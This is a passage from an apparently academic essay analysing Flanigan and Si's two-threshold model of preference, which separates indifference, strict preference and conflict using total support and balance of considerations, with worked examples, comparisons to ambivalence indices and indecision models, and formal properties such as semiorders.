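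In 1994, Cacioppo and Berntson reviewed research suggesting that one dimension is not enough to describe attitudes, because positive and negative reactions sometimes move in opposite directions but can also change independently. They therefore described attitudes as points in a plane, which they called *evaluative space*, with positive reactions on one axis and negative reactions on the other. People with little of either are neutral, and people with a lot of both are ambivalent. A textbook chapter, *Dimensional Models*, describes a grid on which participants tick one box to report both reactions. Flanigan and Si cite evaluative space as closely related to their model, and match its neutral state to indifference and its most conflicted state to conflict.

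Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999) also suggest why behaviour tends to hide the second dimension. An animal can't approach something and withdraw from it at the same time, so physical limits push behaviour towards a single good-or-bad dimension even if the underlying processes have two. A forced comparison limits people's answers in much the same way.

Not all psychologists accept that positive and negative feelings are separable. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) contrasts the evaluative space model with a model by Russell and Carroll, in which happiness and sadness are polar opposites that exclude each other. I don't think the two-score model of preference depends on this dispute, because s+ and s− add up reasons, not feelings. The student can have strong reasons for law and strong reasons for philosophy even if she can only feel one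 way at a time.

Another difference is that evaluative space describes an attitude to one thing, whereas s+ and s− describe a comparison between two. Someone who loves and hates the law equally would have no reason to favour either of two identical law firms. She is ambivalent about each firm, but every gap between them is zero, so r is zero. Someone else might be delighted with each of two holidays but badly torn between them, because one has better food and the other has better beaches. Asking people about their mixed feelings towards each option separately would therefore give the wrong answer about whether they are in conflict over the choice.

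### Indices of ambivalence

To measure ambivalence, researchers usually ask two questions. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, give a typical wording: the respondent thinks about the positive aspects of something and says how positive her evaluation of it is, then does the same for the negative aspects. A formula then combines the positive rating, P, with the negative rating, N. The earliest, by Kaplan (1972), appears in *Ambivalence versus Valence* as

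(P + N) − |P − N|

and a later one, by Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995), is

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

With s+ in place of P and s− in place of N, Kaplan's index is r minus the size of κ, and Thompson's is half of r minus the size of κ. Kaplan's always equals twice the weaker rating, so the stronger one makes no difference to it. In Thompson's, raising the stronger rating lowers the score. Here are four possible respondents, using scales from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"):

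| P | N | Kaplan | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

Both indices give the highest score to the person with strong feelings on both sides. But Kaplan's gives the same score to someone who hardly cares (1 and 1) as to someone strongly in favour (6 and 1). Thompson's separates those two but gives the person who hardly cares the same score as someone with a mild, mixed view (4 and 2). Any single index will have a problem like this. We can't tell from a low ambivalence score whether a person is indifferent or decided, so the threshold rule uses r and κ separately.

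Some evidence suggests that people can give the two ratings meaningfully. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, asked 100 German students to imagine a fellow student described by four adjectives, zero to four of them negative. The students rated their positive reactions while ignoring the negative ones, and vice versa, and said how mixed their feelings were. The difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.82 with how much they liked the person. Thompson's index correlated at 0.62 with reported mixed feelings, and Kaplan's at 0.57. Both indices were highest, on average, when two adjectives were positive and two negative.

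These correlations are respectable, but the two-score model also requires the ratings to separate an indifferent person from a conflicted one, and the experiment can't show whether they would. Every participant read four strongly positive or negative adjectives. Riketta therefore varied the balance of the description but kept its total fixed, and nobody read a description that gave them almost nothing to react to.

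### Weight and balance of evidence

Keynes drew a similar distinction for evidence in 1921. He called the amount of relevant evidence its *weight*, and suggested, as a metaphor, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence while probability measures the difference. His example of an urn of black and white balls resembles the earlier coin example. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half both when you know that half the balls are white and when you don't know the proportions, but you have more evidence for it in the first case. New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight.

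James Joyce, in "How Probabilities Reflect Evidence" (2005), also separates the balance of evidence from its weight. He argues that the weightier the evidence, the more stable a probability tends to be when new evidence comes in. If you have drawn 1,000 balls and half were white, one more white ball will hardly change the probability you assign to drawing white.

The arithmetic in Keynes's metaphor is the same as in the definitions of r and κ, but the analogy only goes so far. Support for an option is a reason to choose it. It isn't evidence that some proposition is true, such as the proposition that the option is better. This makes a difference at both ends of the scale:

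- When weight is low, you know little, and it often makes sense to look for more evidence. When total support is low, you may know everything about the two options and simply have no reason to care which you get.
- When weight is high and the evidence is evenly balanced, you can be quite settled. After 1,000 draws you are confident that about half the balls are white. When total support is high and evenly balanced, you are torn, and you may stay torn however much you learn.

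It would therefore be a mistake to apply advice from one field, such as "gather more evidence when r is low", to the other. Epistemology also has no ready-made measure. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, notes that there is no accepted way to formalise weight, and Keynes himself wasn't sure it had much practical significance.

### How finely to divide considerations

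The most serious difficulty with r, in my view, is that it depends on how we divide up a person's considerations. Suppose someone compares two flats by comfort alone. Comfort has a weight of 1, and flat x is ahead by 0.10, so r and κ are both 0.10. Now suppose we replace comfort with quiet and light, each with a weight of one half. Flat x is quieter by 0.90 and flat y is brighter by 0.70, so quiet adds 0.45 to s+ and light adds 0.35 to s−. The balance is still 0.10, but total support has risen to 0.80, and the relative balance has fallen from 1 to 0.125. If the total-support threshold is between 0.10 and 0.80, she no longer counts as indifferent and may well count as being in conflict, even though we have changed only how we describe her considerations.

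Splitting a consideration never lowers r. It raises r when the parts favour different options and leaves it unchanged when they favour the same one. If x had been slightly ahead on both quiet and light, for example, the two gains would have added up to the same 0.10. We could therefore remove all conflict by merging everything into a single overall consideration, or put almost everyone in conflict by splitting repeatedly or even inventing parts that cancel out.

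Keynes's account of weight has a related problem. He counted evidence as relevant if part of it was favourable and part unfavourable, even if the whole left the probability unchanged. The weight of a body of evidence may then depend on what one treats as its parts. In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) discusses a broader version of the problem, that how far evidence supports a conclusion depends on the language we use to describe it. He argues that this affects any account of how we should draw conclusions from evidence, including informal ones. If the same is true of preferences, replacing the formulas with informal talk of "reasons on both sides" won't avoid the problem of how to count those reasons.

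One way to justify one division over another is to let the person decide. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in their own words how a decision rule should behave, and then asking them to explain particular answers so that further considerations come up. People can then recognise and correct the resulting list. But an articulate person may name quiet and light where someone else just says "comfort", and would then look more conflicted even if they both felt exactly the same about the flats. Flanigan and Si also mention evidence that people reason in more complex ways when they expect to be held accountable. If so, r may partly measure how much the interviewer pressed people to explain their answers.

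Another answer uses the requirement that each consideration rank all the options. If the person can say without difficulty which of any two flats is more comfortable, comfort can stand as one consideration. If she is torn about comfort itself, we have to split it, and we stop splitting when she can rank the flats without difficulty on each part. However, we would then be explaining her conflicts with considerations that we had chosen by looking at those conflicts. We would learn more if we chose the considerations using some comparisons and then checked whether they predicted her conflict in others.

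Researchers could also use the same list of considerations for everybody. Flanigan and Si cite work on Moral Foundations Theory, which finds that people's moral judgments cluster into several dimensions, such as harm and fairness. A common list would make r easier to compare between people, but it would divide some people's considerations in the wrong places. In practice, the designer of a study often decides what counts as a separate consideration. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, every recorded feature of a candidate is a separate consideration, so someone who recorded fewer, broader features could find less conflict in the same person.

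I don't think any of these answers is fully satisfactory. A single net score has an advantage here, because the balance κ stays the same however we divide things up. But with κ alone we can no longer tell the choice of career from the choice of firm. It seems better to keep r but to treat a finding of conflict with some suspicion if a slightly coarser list would make it disappear.

### Considerations that depend on other decisions

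So far, each gap has depended only on the two options. But an automated rule makes many decisions, and some considerations apply to the rule as a whole. Suppose a rule must give out two equally valuable items, one at a time, each to either Ann or Ben. Someone who cares about equal shares assigns utility 1 to a rule that gives each of them one item and 0 to a rule that gives both items to the same person.

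Now ask her who should get the first item. If the second will go to Ben, equal shares favours Ann by a gap of 1. If the second will go to Ann, it favours Ben by the same amount. Flanigan and Si call such considerations "inseparable", because what they favour in one decision depends on the others. To get a single number, they suppose that the person somehow combines the gaps across all possible rules, and the result depends on how she does it:

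- If she takes the average, the gaps cancel out, and equal shares adds nothing to either score.
- If she takes the maximum, she counts the strongest case for Ann, which is 1, and separately the strongest case for Ben, which is also 1. Equal shares then adds its full weight to both scores.

Suppose equal shares has a weight of 0.6 and helping family has the remaining 0.4, because Ann is her sister. Giving Ann one of the two items is halfway to the best result for family, so the gap is 0.5 and family adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the support for Ann.

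| Method | Support for Ann | Support for Ben | r | κ | κ divided by r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The average gives a small amount of support, all of it for Ann, while the maximum gives a great deal of support, divided almost evenly. The balance is the same either way, and Flanigan and Si prove that it must be. Half the gaps are +1 and half are −1, so swapping Ann and Ben only reorders the list. Any method of combining the gaps that ignores their order must therefore add the same amount to both sides.

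Flanigan and Si later use a shortcut, writing r as the weighted sum of the absolute values of the gaps and κ as the weighted sum of the signed gaps. This works for the average but not for the maximum, because it would count equal shares as 0.6 in favour of Ann and nothing in favour of Ben.

Neither method describes this person very well. The average makes equal shares look irrelevant, although she cares about them most. She looks torn under the maximum, even though she knows exactly what she wants. If we asked her, she would probably say that it depends on who gets the other item, so the simplest remedy is to tell her that.

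If we instead force her to choose, her answers will lean towards Ann for each item. A rule based only on those answers would give both items to Ann. By her own weights, that rule scores 0.4, while a rule that splits the items scores 0.8. Flanigan and Si show that when a consideration supports both options equally, as here, forced comparisons about single decisions can't reveal its weight, no matter how many we ask.

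A consideration that supports the two options unequally does affect the average, but in a misleading way. Suppose the person cares only that Ann gets 60% of the items, and scores each rule by the sum of the squared differences between the two shares and the targets of 60% and 40%. Giving Ann and Ben one item each is still the best result. But giving both to Ben misses the target by more than giving both to Ann does, so the support for Ann on the first item (0.70, if Ben gets the second) is stronger than the support for Ben (0.30, if Ann gets the second). The average favours Ann by 0.20 on each item, and the answers again point to a rule that gives her both.

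Flanigan and Si point out that one can apply the same scores to whole rules, which leaves nothing to average. In the example with equal shares and family, when splitting the items is compared with giving both to Ann, equal shares adds 0.6 in favour of splitting and family adds 0.2 against it, so r is 0.8 and κ is 0.4. But people would have to compare entire rules, and with twenty items to give out instead of two, there are more than a million rules.

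## The two thresholds and the regions they create

Once a person's considerations have produced the two scores for a pair, Flanigan and Si use two thresholds to say which state she is in. The total-support threshold, τ_r, is an amount of support. The balance threshold, τ_κ, is a fraction between 0 and 1. The rule works as follows:

1. If r is less than τ_r, she is indifferent, whatever the balance.
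2. If r is at least τ_r, she strictly prefers x when κ ≥ τ_κ × r, and strictly prefers y when −κ ≥ τ_κ × r.
3. If r is at least τ_r and neither condition in step 2 holds, she is in conflict.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. The student choosing between law and philosophy has total support of 0.62 and a balance of 0.02 in favour of law. To prefer law strictly, she would need a balance of at least 0.25 × 0.62, or about 0.16, so she is in conflict. When she compares the two law firms, the balance is again 0.02, but total support is only 0.02, so she is indifferent.

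Flanigan and Si apply the same steps to whole decision rules. The person who cared about equal shares and about her sister Ann had total support of 0.8 and a balance of 0.4 in favour of splitting the items over giving both to Ann. That balance exceeds the 0.2 she needs, so she strictly prefers to split them, even though she would like to help her sister.

### Regions, shares and ratios

Each pair of options is a point on a plane with s+ on the horizontal axis and s− on the vertical axis. Indifference fills a triangle at the origin, with corners at (0, 0), (τ_r, 0) and (0, τ_r). Outside the triangle, two rays from the origin separate the other three states. Conflict is the wedge between the rays, around the diagonal where the two scores are equal. Strict preference for x is the wedge next to the horizontal axis, and strict preference for y is the wedge next to the vertical axis.

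The rays are straight because the second threshold applies to the relative balance, which doesn't change when both scores grow in proportion. The condition for strictly preferring x is

s+ − s− ≥ τ_κ × (s+ plus s−),

and collecting terms gives

(1 − τ_κ) × s+ ≥ (1 + τ_κ) × s−.

So the support for x must be at least λ = (1 + τ_κ)/(1 − τ_κ) times the support against it. Equivalently, x must have a share of at least (1 + τ_κ)/2 of the total support. These forms are easier to interpret than τ_κ itself:

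| τ_κ | Share needed to win | Ratio needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 3 to 2 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 5 to 3 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 7 to 3 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 100% | No opposition at all |

At τ_κ = 0 nobody is ever in conflict, and any surplus of support determines the preference. At τ_κ = 1 even the smallest opposing reason puts a person in conflict, provided total support is high enough. This requires all considerations to agree, which leaves too many pairs unranked. Values in between allow a person's stronger reasons to override her weaker ones, but only by a margin that grows with total support. With τ_κ at 0.25, she needs a balance of 0.10 when total support is 0.40 and 0.20 when it is 0.80.

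Flanigan and Si allow τ_r to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If each consideration supports only one option, total support can't exceed 1, because the weights sum to 1 and no gap is larger than 1. Any τ_r above 1 would then make the person indifferent about everything. The wider range is for considerations that depend on other decisions, because one method of combining their gaps can add a consideration's full weight to both scores, as with equal shares in the example of Ann and Ben.

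### Three pairs with the same balance

The results below follow from the definition by arithmetic. They test whether the rule is coherent and plausible, but are not evidence about how people behave.

Keep both thresholds at 0.25, and take three pairs in which x is ahead by exactly the same amount.

| s+ | s− | r | κ | κ divided by r | Share for x | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 75% | Indifference |
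| 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 65% | Strict preference for x |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 56% | Conflict |

Only the middle row meets both thresholds. The top row has one-sided support but too little of it, and the bottom row has plenty of support but x's share of it is too small.

No threshold on κ, or set of thresholds, could separate these pairs, because κ is the same in all three. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) includes a rule with one such threshold among its five models of why someone might decline to choose which of two patients receives a kidney. In its Min-δ model, leaving random error aside, a person is undecided when the utilities of the two options differ by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, she prefers x in all three pairs, and with a threshold of 0.15, she is undecided in all three. A single threshold on the relative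 balance wouldn't help either, because it would make the top row the clearest preference of the three.

In many cases, the net score alone is still enough to tell whether she has a strict preference. With both thresholds at 0.25 and total support no higher than 1, she always has one if the balance is 0.25 or more, and never if it is below 0.0625. Between these values, we also need r. Below 0.0625, we need r to tell whether she is indifferent or torn.

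The two kinds of rule also give different results when the stakes rise. Suppose the scores are 0.30 and 0.20, and then every difference between the options doubles, making the scores 0.60 and 0.40. The balance rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Under a Min-δ rule with a threshold of 0.15, the person goes from being undecided to having a preference. Under Flanigan and Si's rule, she remains in conflict because x has 60% of the support both times. This second result seems closer to ordinary experience. A choice between two jobs in different cities doesn't usually become easier because both the salary gap and the distance from one's family have doubled.

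A drawback is that adding the same amount of support to both sides can change the result. Adding 0.07 to each side of (0.15, 0.05) gives (0.22, 0.12), and adding another 0.23 to each side gives (0.45, 0.35). On many accounts of weighing pros and cons, such additions should make no difference. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) shows that if a way of comparing sets of arguments is transitive and monotonic and satisfies a condition called preferential independence, then adding arguments that cancel each other out never changes a preference.

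Flanigan and Si can defend the step from preference to conflict. On their account, someone who is torn can't simply cancel strong reasons against each other, so we can't assume that she does. The step from indifference to preference is harder to defend, because new reasons that favour neither option overall have made her prefer x. The best explanation is probably that x was ahead all along, but she had no cause to notice until the choice mattered more.

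### A separate cutoff for each side

Flanigan and Si describe the four states informally in terms of high and low scores, which suggests a simpler rule. Under this rule, a score is high if it is at least 0.2. A person prefers an option if only that option's score is high, is indifferent if neither score is high, and is in conflict if both are. This divides the map into four rectangles instead of a triangle and three wedges.

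The simpler rule gives the same verdicts on all three pairs above, so that example can't tell us which rule is better. But the rules disagree elsewhere:

- With scores of 0.60 and 0.30, both are high, so separate cutoffs give conflict. The two-threshold rule gives a strict preference for x, which has twice as much support as y.
- With scores of 0.18 and 0.18, neither is high, so separate cutoffs give indifference. The two-threshold rule gives conflict, because total support is 0.36 and it divides evenly.

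The first disagreement favours the two-threshold rule, because separate cutoffs don't depend on how far apart the scores are. With scores of 0.21 and 0.19, only the first is high, so the person is classed as having a clear preference even though the scores differ by just 0.02. With scores of 0.79 and 0.21, both are high, so she is classed as torn even though x is ahead by 0.58. Separate cutoffs would suit someone who regards a serious enough loss as a barrier to choosing x, however large the gain. As a general account of being torn, they seem to pick out the wrong cases.

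The second disagreement is less clear. It depends on whether two modest, opposing reasons add up to a lot at stake, and the argument that they do is weaker than it looks.

McElfresh and colleagues also have models with cutoffs on each option. In Min-U, a person is undecided because both options fall below a threshold of utility, and in Max-U because both exceed one. Under the Max-U formula, however, exceeding the threshold does not guarantee indecision. The formula gives indecision a score of twice the lower utility minus the threshold, and without random error the person gives whichever response scores highest. With utilities of 0.60 and 0.30 and a threshold of 0.2, indecision scores 0.40 and the better option scores 0.60, so the person chooses that option. When both utilities are far above the threshold, the person is undecided only if the better option has less than about twice the utility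 of the other, so the formula behaves a little like a required ratio between the utilities.

Flanigan and Si compare their indifference to Min-U, and their conflict to a hybrid of Max-U and Min-δ. In their view, the main difference is that McElfresh and colleagues start from a utility for each option, whereas s+ and s− come from competing considerations. Two identical patients who are both excellent candidates for a kidney would exceed any reasonable utility cutoff, so Max-U would produce the kind of indecision people feel between two attractive options. But no consideration separates the two patients, so r is zero and the two-threshold rule gives indifference, provided τ_r is above zero.

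### When a reason against an option helps it

For an example near the edge of the triangle, suppose the student compares two more law firms that are equal except that firm x pays better. The gap in pay is 0.6 and her weight on pay is 0.4, so s+ is 0.24 and s− is zero. With τ_r at 0.25, she is indifferent.

Then firm x lengthens its working hours slightly. Firm y is now better by 0.1 on time for family, which has a weight of 0.2, so s− rises by 0.02. Total support rises to 0.26, which is above the threshold, and firm x has 92% of it. She now strictly prefers firm x, even though the only change is one that she dislikes.

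If the hours at firm x keep getting worse and its work also becomes much duller, she passes through every state in turn. She is indifferent while s− is below 0.01 and prefers firm x until s− passes 0.144. She is then in conflict until s− reaches 0.40, where she begins to prefer firm y. The change from indifference to preferring firm x is anomalous, because one would not expect making an option worse to make a person more inclined towards it. With these thresholds, the anomaly can occur whenever the support for x is between about 0.16 and 0.25 and there is little against it.

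The result is a poor account of what people want, and Flanigan and Si intend the states to describe a person's preferences before anything distorts her answers. It might still describe how attention affects some people's behavior. Perhaps a difference in pay alone isn't enough to make the student think about the choice, but the longer hours are, and once she thinks about it she sees that the better pay outweighs them.

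The same thing happens in referendums. Suppose a reform passes only if at least 25% of the electorate votes and at least 62.5% of the votes are in favour. If 24% vote yes and nobody votes no, the reform fails. If another 2% vote no, turnout reaches 26% and the reform passes. Its opponents would have done better to stay at home, which is why voting theorists call this the *no-show paradox*. *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy proofness* describes procedures that avoid it. Their quorum applies to the number of votes for change, not to turnout.

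Maniquet and Morelli (2015), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, also favour a quorum on votes for the reform, in a model where nobody knows in advance how many voters there are. They show that a turnout quorum can block a reform that the planner who designs the vote would want, or pass one the planner would not. A quorum on votes in favour avoids both problems. They also find that it performs better even when the planner wants to reproduce the outcomes that a turnout quorum is supposed to deliver.

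The part of the referendum argument about voters staying at home to manipulate the result doesn't apply to considerations, but the repair does. We can require the larger score, rather than the sum of the scores, to reach a cutoff, and leave the balance threshold as it is. Then x is strictly preferred only if s+ reaches the cutoff and is at least λ times s−. Raising s− can't help x meet either condition, so the anomaly cannot arise.

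The table compares the three rules. Flanigan and Si's rule has both thresholds at 0.25, and the other two have a cutoff of 0.2. The repaired rule also keeps the balance threshold of 0.25.

| s+ and s− | Flanigan and Si | Separate cutoffs | Larger score and balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.30 | Prefers x | Conflict | Prefers x |
| 0.18 and 0.18 | Conflict | Indifference | Indifference |
| 0.21 and 0.19 | Conflict | Prefers x | Conflict |
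| 0.24 and 0 | Indifference | Prefers x | Prefers x |
| 0.24 and 0.02 | Prefers x | Prefers x | Prefers x |

The repaired rule also gives the intended verdicts on the three pairs with a balance of 0.10. It no longer treats reasons on opposite sides as adding up to a larger stake, but that may be no great loss. Under the original rule, a person who doesn't care about an unopposed advantage of 0.24 is torn between an advantage of 0.13 and a disadvantage of 0.13, which would be odd, since each is smaller than 0.24.

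The repair does not change how r depends on the way we divide up considerations. When we replaced the comfort of the two flats with quiet and light, the larger score rose from 0.10 to 0.45, and the person went from indifference to conflict under both versions of the rule.

### Considerations that don't bear on the pair

An inactive consideration, one that gives no reason to pick either option, adds nothing to s+ or s−. It can still affect the result, because the weights must sum to 1. If we add an inactive consideration with weight w, we have to multiply all the other weights by 1 − w. This shrinks s+, s−, r and κ by the same factor, so the relative balance stays the same.

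Adding an inactive consideration moves the point on the map along a straight line towards the origin. The point can't cross either ray, so a preference never becomes a conflict, or a conflict a preference. But the point can enter the triangle of indifference. For the pair with scores of 0.22 and 0.12, suppose we learn that the person also cares a great deal about animal welfare, which has nothing to do with either option. If its weight is 0.3, total support falls from 0.34 to 0.24, and her strict preference becomes indifference. The pair (0.45, 0.35) would stay in conflict unless the new consideration had a weight above about 0.69.

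Whether this is a fault depends on what "too little at stake" means. If it means too little compared with everything else the person cares about, a longer list of concerns should make more choices look trivial. If it means too little for her to have a view about these two options, then learning that she loves animals should change nothing.

A better remedy for this problem is probably to fix the list of considerations before setting τ_r, and to reset τ_r whenever the list changes. Dividing r by the combined weight of the considerations that bear on the pair would undo the treatment of the bag and the sandwich. If a slight dislike of litter is the only consideration that separates them, it would have all of that weight, and a large gap on it would look like a large stake.

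Dom, another model by McElfresh and colleagues, works much less well with such considerations. In this model, a person chooses a patient only if that patient is ahead by at least a threshold amount on every feature. Their survey describes patients by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. If the threshold is above zero, the person is undecided between any two patients with the same number of dependents, however much they differ in age and drinking.

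Dilution can also come from the number of decisions. In the version of the model that Flanigan and Si simulate, the utility of a decision rule is an average over all cases. If there are a thousand cases, changing the decision in one of them can change the utility by at most 0.001 on any consideration, so total support can't exceed 0.001. With τ_r at 0.25, a person would then be indifferent about every decision, however important. Flanigan and Si avoid this by not dividing by the number of cases in their simulations. The relative balance is the same either way, so this choice affects only the total-support threshold.

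### Pairs on the boundary

A value equal to a threshold meets it. If r equals τ_r, the person isn't indifferent, and if her relative balance equals τ_κ, she has a strict preference. For example, scores of 0.50 and 0.30 give x 62.5% of the support, which is just enough for a strict preference when τ_κ is 0.25.

The definition gives contradictory preferences in a few cases. If τ_κ is zero and the scores are equal, the conditions for preferring x and for preferring y both hold. Flanigan and Si notice this and assign one of the two preferences arbitrarily. Their remark doesn't cover a similar problem when τ_r is zero. If two options are identical, r and κ are both zero. Since r is not less than τ_r, the person isn't indifferent, and since zero is at least τ_κ × 0 whatever the value of τ_κ, she strictly prefers each option to the other.

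Nobody strictly prefers an option to an exact copy of it, so the definition needs a small correction. To make a person indifferent between identical options, we could either require τ_r to be above zero or count the person as indifferent when r is less than *or equal to* τ_r.

Even after this correction, setting τ_r to zero implausibly puts someone with a barely perceptible reason on each side in conflict about the bag and the sandwich, just as she is about her mother and the 1,000 strangers. Keeping τ_r positive but setting τ_κ to zero has the opposite defect, since she could be indifferent but never in conflict.

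When both thresholds are above zero, a tiny change in the scores can't reverse a strict preference, because a person must pass through conflict or indifference to get from preferring x to preferring y. On each side of the diagonal, indifference, conflict and a strict preference meet at one point. With both thresholds at 0.25, one such point has scores of about 0.156 and 0.094, and very small changes there can lead to any of the three.

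### Where the threshold values could come from

The definition doesn't specify threshold values. Flanigan and Si chose 0.25 for one set of simulations so that indecision would be fairly common but not dominant, and in another set they tried values from 0 to 0.8. These choices are reasonable for studying a model, but they aren't evidence that anyone's thresholds are near 0.25.

The three-pair example doesn't depend much on the exact thresholds. It comes out the same for any τ_r above 0.20 and up to 0.34, combined with any τ_κ above 0.125 and up to about 0.29. The middle pair is the most sensitive to the choice. If we required a two-thirds share (τ_κ = 1/3), the person would be in conflict about that pair.

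If the thresholds are facts about a person, we could in principle measure them separately. We can find τ_r using pairs that differ in only one respect, because all the support is then on one side and the balance threshold makes no difference. Suppose two firms differ only in pay, and the student starts to care which one she joins when the gap reaches 0.5. With a weight of 0.4 on pay, her τ_r is 0.2. We can find τ_κ by starting with a pair that leaves her torn and gradually improving one option until she prefers it. If she first prefers it when the scores are 0.50 and 0.30, her τ_κ is 0.25.

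This method could also test the repair to the rule, by raising two equal scores together from zero until the student switches from saying she doesn't care to saying she is torn. If her τ_r is 0.2, she should switch when each score reaches 0.10 if her answer depends on total support, but only when each reaches 0.20 if it depends on the larger score.

For these measurements, we assume that we already know her weights and scales, and that she can tell us whether she is indifferent or torn. Estimating everything at once from noisy answers is harder.

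The thresholds might instead depend on the purpose of the rule. A hospital might use software to decide clear cases and send hard ones to a committee. It could choose τ_κ by asking how one-sided the reasons must be before it is safe to skip the committee, which would depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how much of the committee's time a review would take. The software might then decide a case over which the patient's family was still torn, but the hospital's threshold would not be evidence that they were wrong about their own state of mind.

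On either view, using one value of τ_κ for every choice is a strong assumption. A person might accept 55% of the support when picking a restaurant but want 90% before agreeing to surgery. One could let τ_κ rise with r, which would bend the two rays outward and enlarge the region of conflict at high stakes. Flanigan and Si keep it constant, so their rule requires the same share for both choices.

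## What the rule implies for chains of comparisons and small improvements

The two-threshold rule applies to one pair at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will prefer one law firm to a third, even if she prefers the first to a second and the second to the third. The results below follow from Flanigan and Si's definition by short proofs, except where they are credited to other work.

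Assume that each consideration gives every option a fixed utility, whatever we compare the option with, and that weights and thresholds stay the same throughout. Two facts follow:

- The balance adds up along a chain: κ(x, z) = κ(x, y) + κ(y, z). Each κ is the difference between two weighted sums of utilities, and the sum for y cancels.
- Total support is a distance: r(x, z) is never more than r(x, y) plus r(y, z). Each consideration contributes its weight times the size of a gap, and going from x to z by way of y can't be shorter than going directly.

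The assumption holds when people compare whole decision rules. It also holds when they compare single decisions, if no consideration depends on the other decisions. When a consideration does depend on them, such as equal shares, the assumption still holds if the person averages the gaps, but it can fail if she uses the largest gap. Flanigan and Si note that such considerations can produce cycles in pairwise answers.

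### Indifference as closeness

A person is indifferent when r is below τ_r, which now means that the two options are less than a certain distance apart. Closeness of this kind isn't transitive, since two towns can each be within an hour's walk of a third but not of each other.

Luce (1956) built a theory of preference around this fact in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, which is also the source of the coffee example. In the original version, quoted by Suzuki (2010) in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last.

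If sweetness is the only consideration and utility falls evenly from 1 at one cube to 0 at five, neighbouring cups differ in utility by 0.0025. Under the two-threshold rule with τ_r at 0.25, the drinker is indifferent between any two cups up to 99 steps apart. At 100 steps, or one cube, she prefers the less sweet cup. She is never in conflict because there is only one consideration.

Luce called a strict preference of this shape a *semiorder*. In the version of the definition that Suzuki gives, it must meet three conditions:

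1. Nothing is preferred to itself.
2. If w is preferred to x, and y to z, then w is preferred to z or y is preferred to x.
3. If w is preferred to x, and x to y, then any further option z is either worse than w or better than y.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for finitely many options, a preference meets these conditions exactly when one can give each option a number so that x is preferred to y whenever x's number is higher by more than a fixed margin. With one consideration, the two-threshold rule is therefore a semiorder, with τ_r as the margin. (It counts a difference of exactly τ_r as enough, but with finitely many options one can adjust the margin to allow for that.)

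Luce's third condition can fail when there are two considerations. Suppose τ_κ stays at 0.25, τ_r is lowered to 0.10, and the student compares philosophy with the same law job at three salaries. Philosophy has 0.45 of support in each comparison because the work is more interesting, while law has 0.30, 0.40 or 0.50 because of its pay. She strictly prefers each higher salary to the one below, since the difference in pay gives 0.10 of support, which is enough to meet τ_r, and nothing opposes it. But she would strictly prefer law to philosophy only if law had at least 0.75 of support, and philosophy to law only if law had 0.27 or less, so she is in conflict between philosophy and each of the three law jobs. The third condition requires philosophy to be worse than the best-paid law job or better than the worst-paid one.

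She may be hesitating because she judges careers on a single blurred scale, and these two are too close together on it for her to see a difference. If so, two successive raises, each large enough that she clearly prefers law with it to law without it, would move law out of the blurred range. If she still cannot rank the careers after both raises, no single scale with a fixed margin can describe her.

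Psychologists have studied *just-noticeable differences*, the smallest changes a person can detect, since the 19th century. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* argues that standard choice theory, with its transitive indifference, is an idealisation that sets these differences to zero. It also mentions Weber's law, which suggests that the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the amount already there. A fixed τ_r is compatible with this only if the same addition raises utility less when there is already more, as when a tenth of a sugar cube is added to coffee that already has five cubes.

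### The balance test as agreement among weightings

If we ignore total support and consider only the balance threshold, x passes the *balance test* against y when s+ is at least λ × s−, where λ is (1 + τ_κ)/(1 − τ_κ), as before. With τ_κ at 0.25, λ is 5/3.

Suppose we let the student's weights vary. We may multiply each weight by any factor between 1 and λ, with a different factor for each consideration, and then compare the options by their new weighted sums. Then x passes the balance test against y exactly when x comes out at least level with y under every such reweighting. The proof has three steps:

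1. After a reweighting, the balance is the sum of factor × ω_j × Δ_j over all considerations.
2. The reweighting that is worst for x uses a factor of 1 wherever x is ahead and λ wherever y is ahead. The balance is then s+ − λ × s−.
3. Every other reweighting is at least as good for x. So x is at least level under all of them exactly when s+ − λ × s− is not negative, and this is the balance test.

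(If τ_κ is 1, λ is infinite. Then x must have no opposition at all, and it stays level or ahead under any positive weights.)

In the student's original choice between law and philosophy, the reweightings disagree:

| Weighting | Pay | Interest | Family time | Balance for law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.32 | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Pay multiplied by 5/3 | +0.53 | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.23 |
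| Interest and family time multiplied by 5/3 | +0.32 | −0.47 | −0.03 | −0.18 |

The balance test is therefore transitive. Under any given reweighting, each option has a single number, so if x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. If the first two comparisons hold under every reweighting, the third does too.

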